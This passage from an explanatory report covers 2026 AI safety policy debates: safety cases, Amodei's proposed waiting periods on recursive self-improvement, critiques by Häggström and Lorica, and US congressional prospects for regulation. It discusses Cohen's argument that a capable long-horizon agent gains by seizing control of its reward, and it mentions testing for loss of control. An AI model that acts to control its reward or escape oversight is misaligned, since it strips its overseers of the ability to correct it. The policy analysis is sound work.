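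OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment researchers' approach to safety cases and recommends established methods from safety engineering. OpenAI has introduced safety cases internally, but a company that judges its own evidence has a commercial reason to accept it.

### Calls to slow down

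Other proposals from 2026 would limit the speed of AI development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei had called for mandatory testing, including tests for loss of control. His September essay went further and called on developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons included the attack on Hugging Face and the fact that AI systems had started to help build their successors. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that developers needed to control the pace.

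At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

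UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei would also require a risk assessment before each new training run and let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model. Hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become.

A waiting period doesn't change what an agent gains by controlling its reward. If Cohen's argument is right, a capable long-horizon agent is as dangerous after a 90-day wait as before it. The delay helps only if researchers use it to find better safeguards. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Anthropic's offer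 is far too small. He supposes that dangerous capabilities are six generations of models away. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

Amodei opposes a complete stop because he considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and believes that developers can build it safely. Cohen and colleagues would not stop all AI development either, but they would require developers to show that a capable LTPA is safe before building it. Part of the disagreement is whether careful work on present methods can make such agents safe or whether that requires a theory nobody has yet.

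Critics of regulation raise more practical objections. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. A horizon limit also needs a precise definition, as the network that forecasts distant rewards shows. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan requires trusting the officials who would control the shutdown, and that leading companies could write rules to exclude competitors. A horizon limit does risk excluding competitors, because a large company can more easily afford inspectors and millions of approval judgments.

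President Trump also opposes binding AI regulation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks that protection against model theft could attract such majorities, and possibly also whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and "kill switches." None of these would limit how far ahead developers train their agents to plan.
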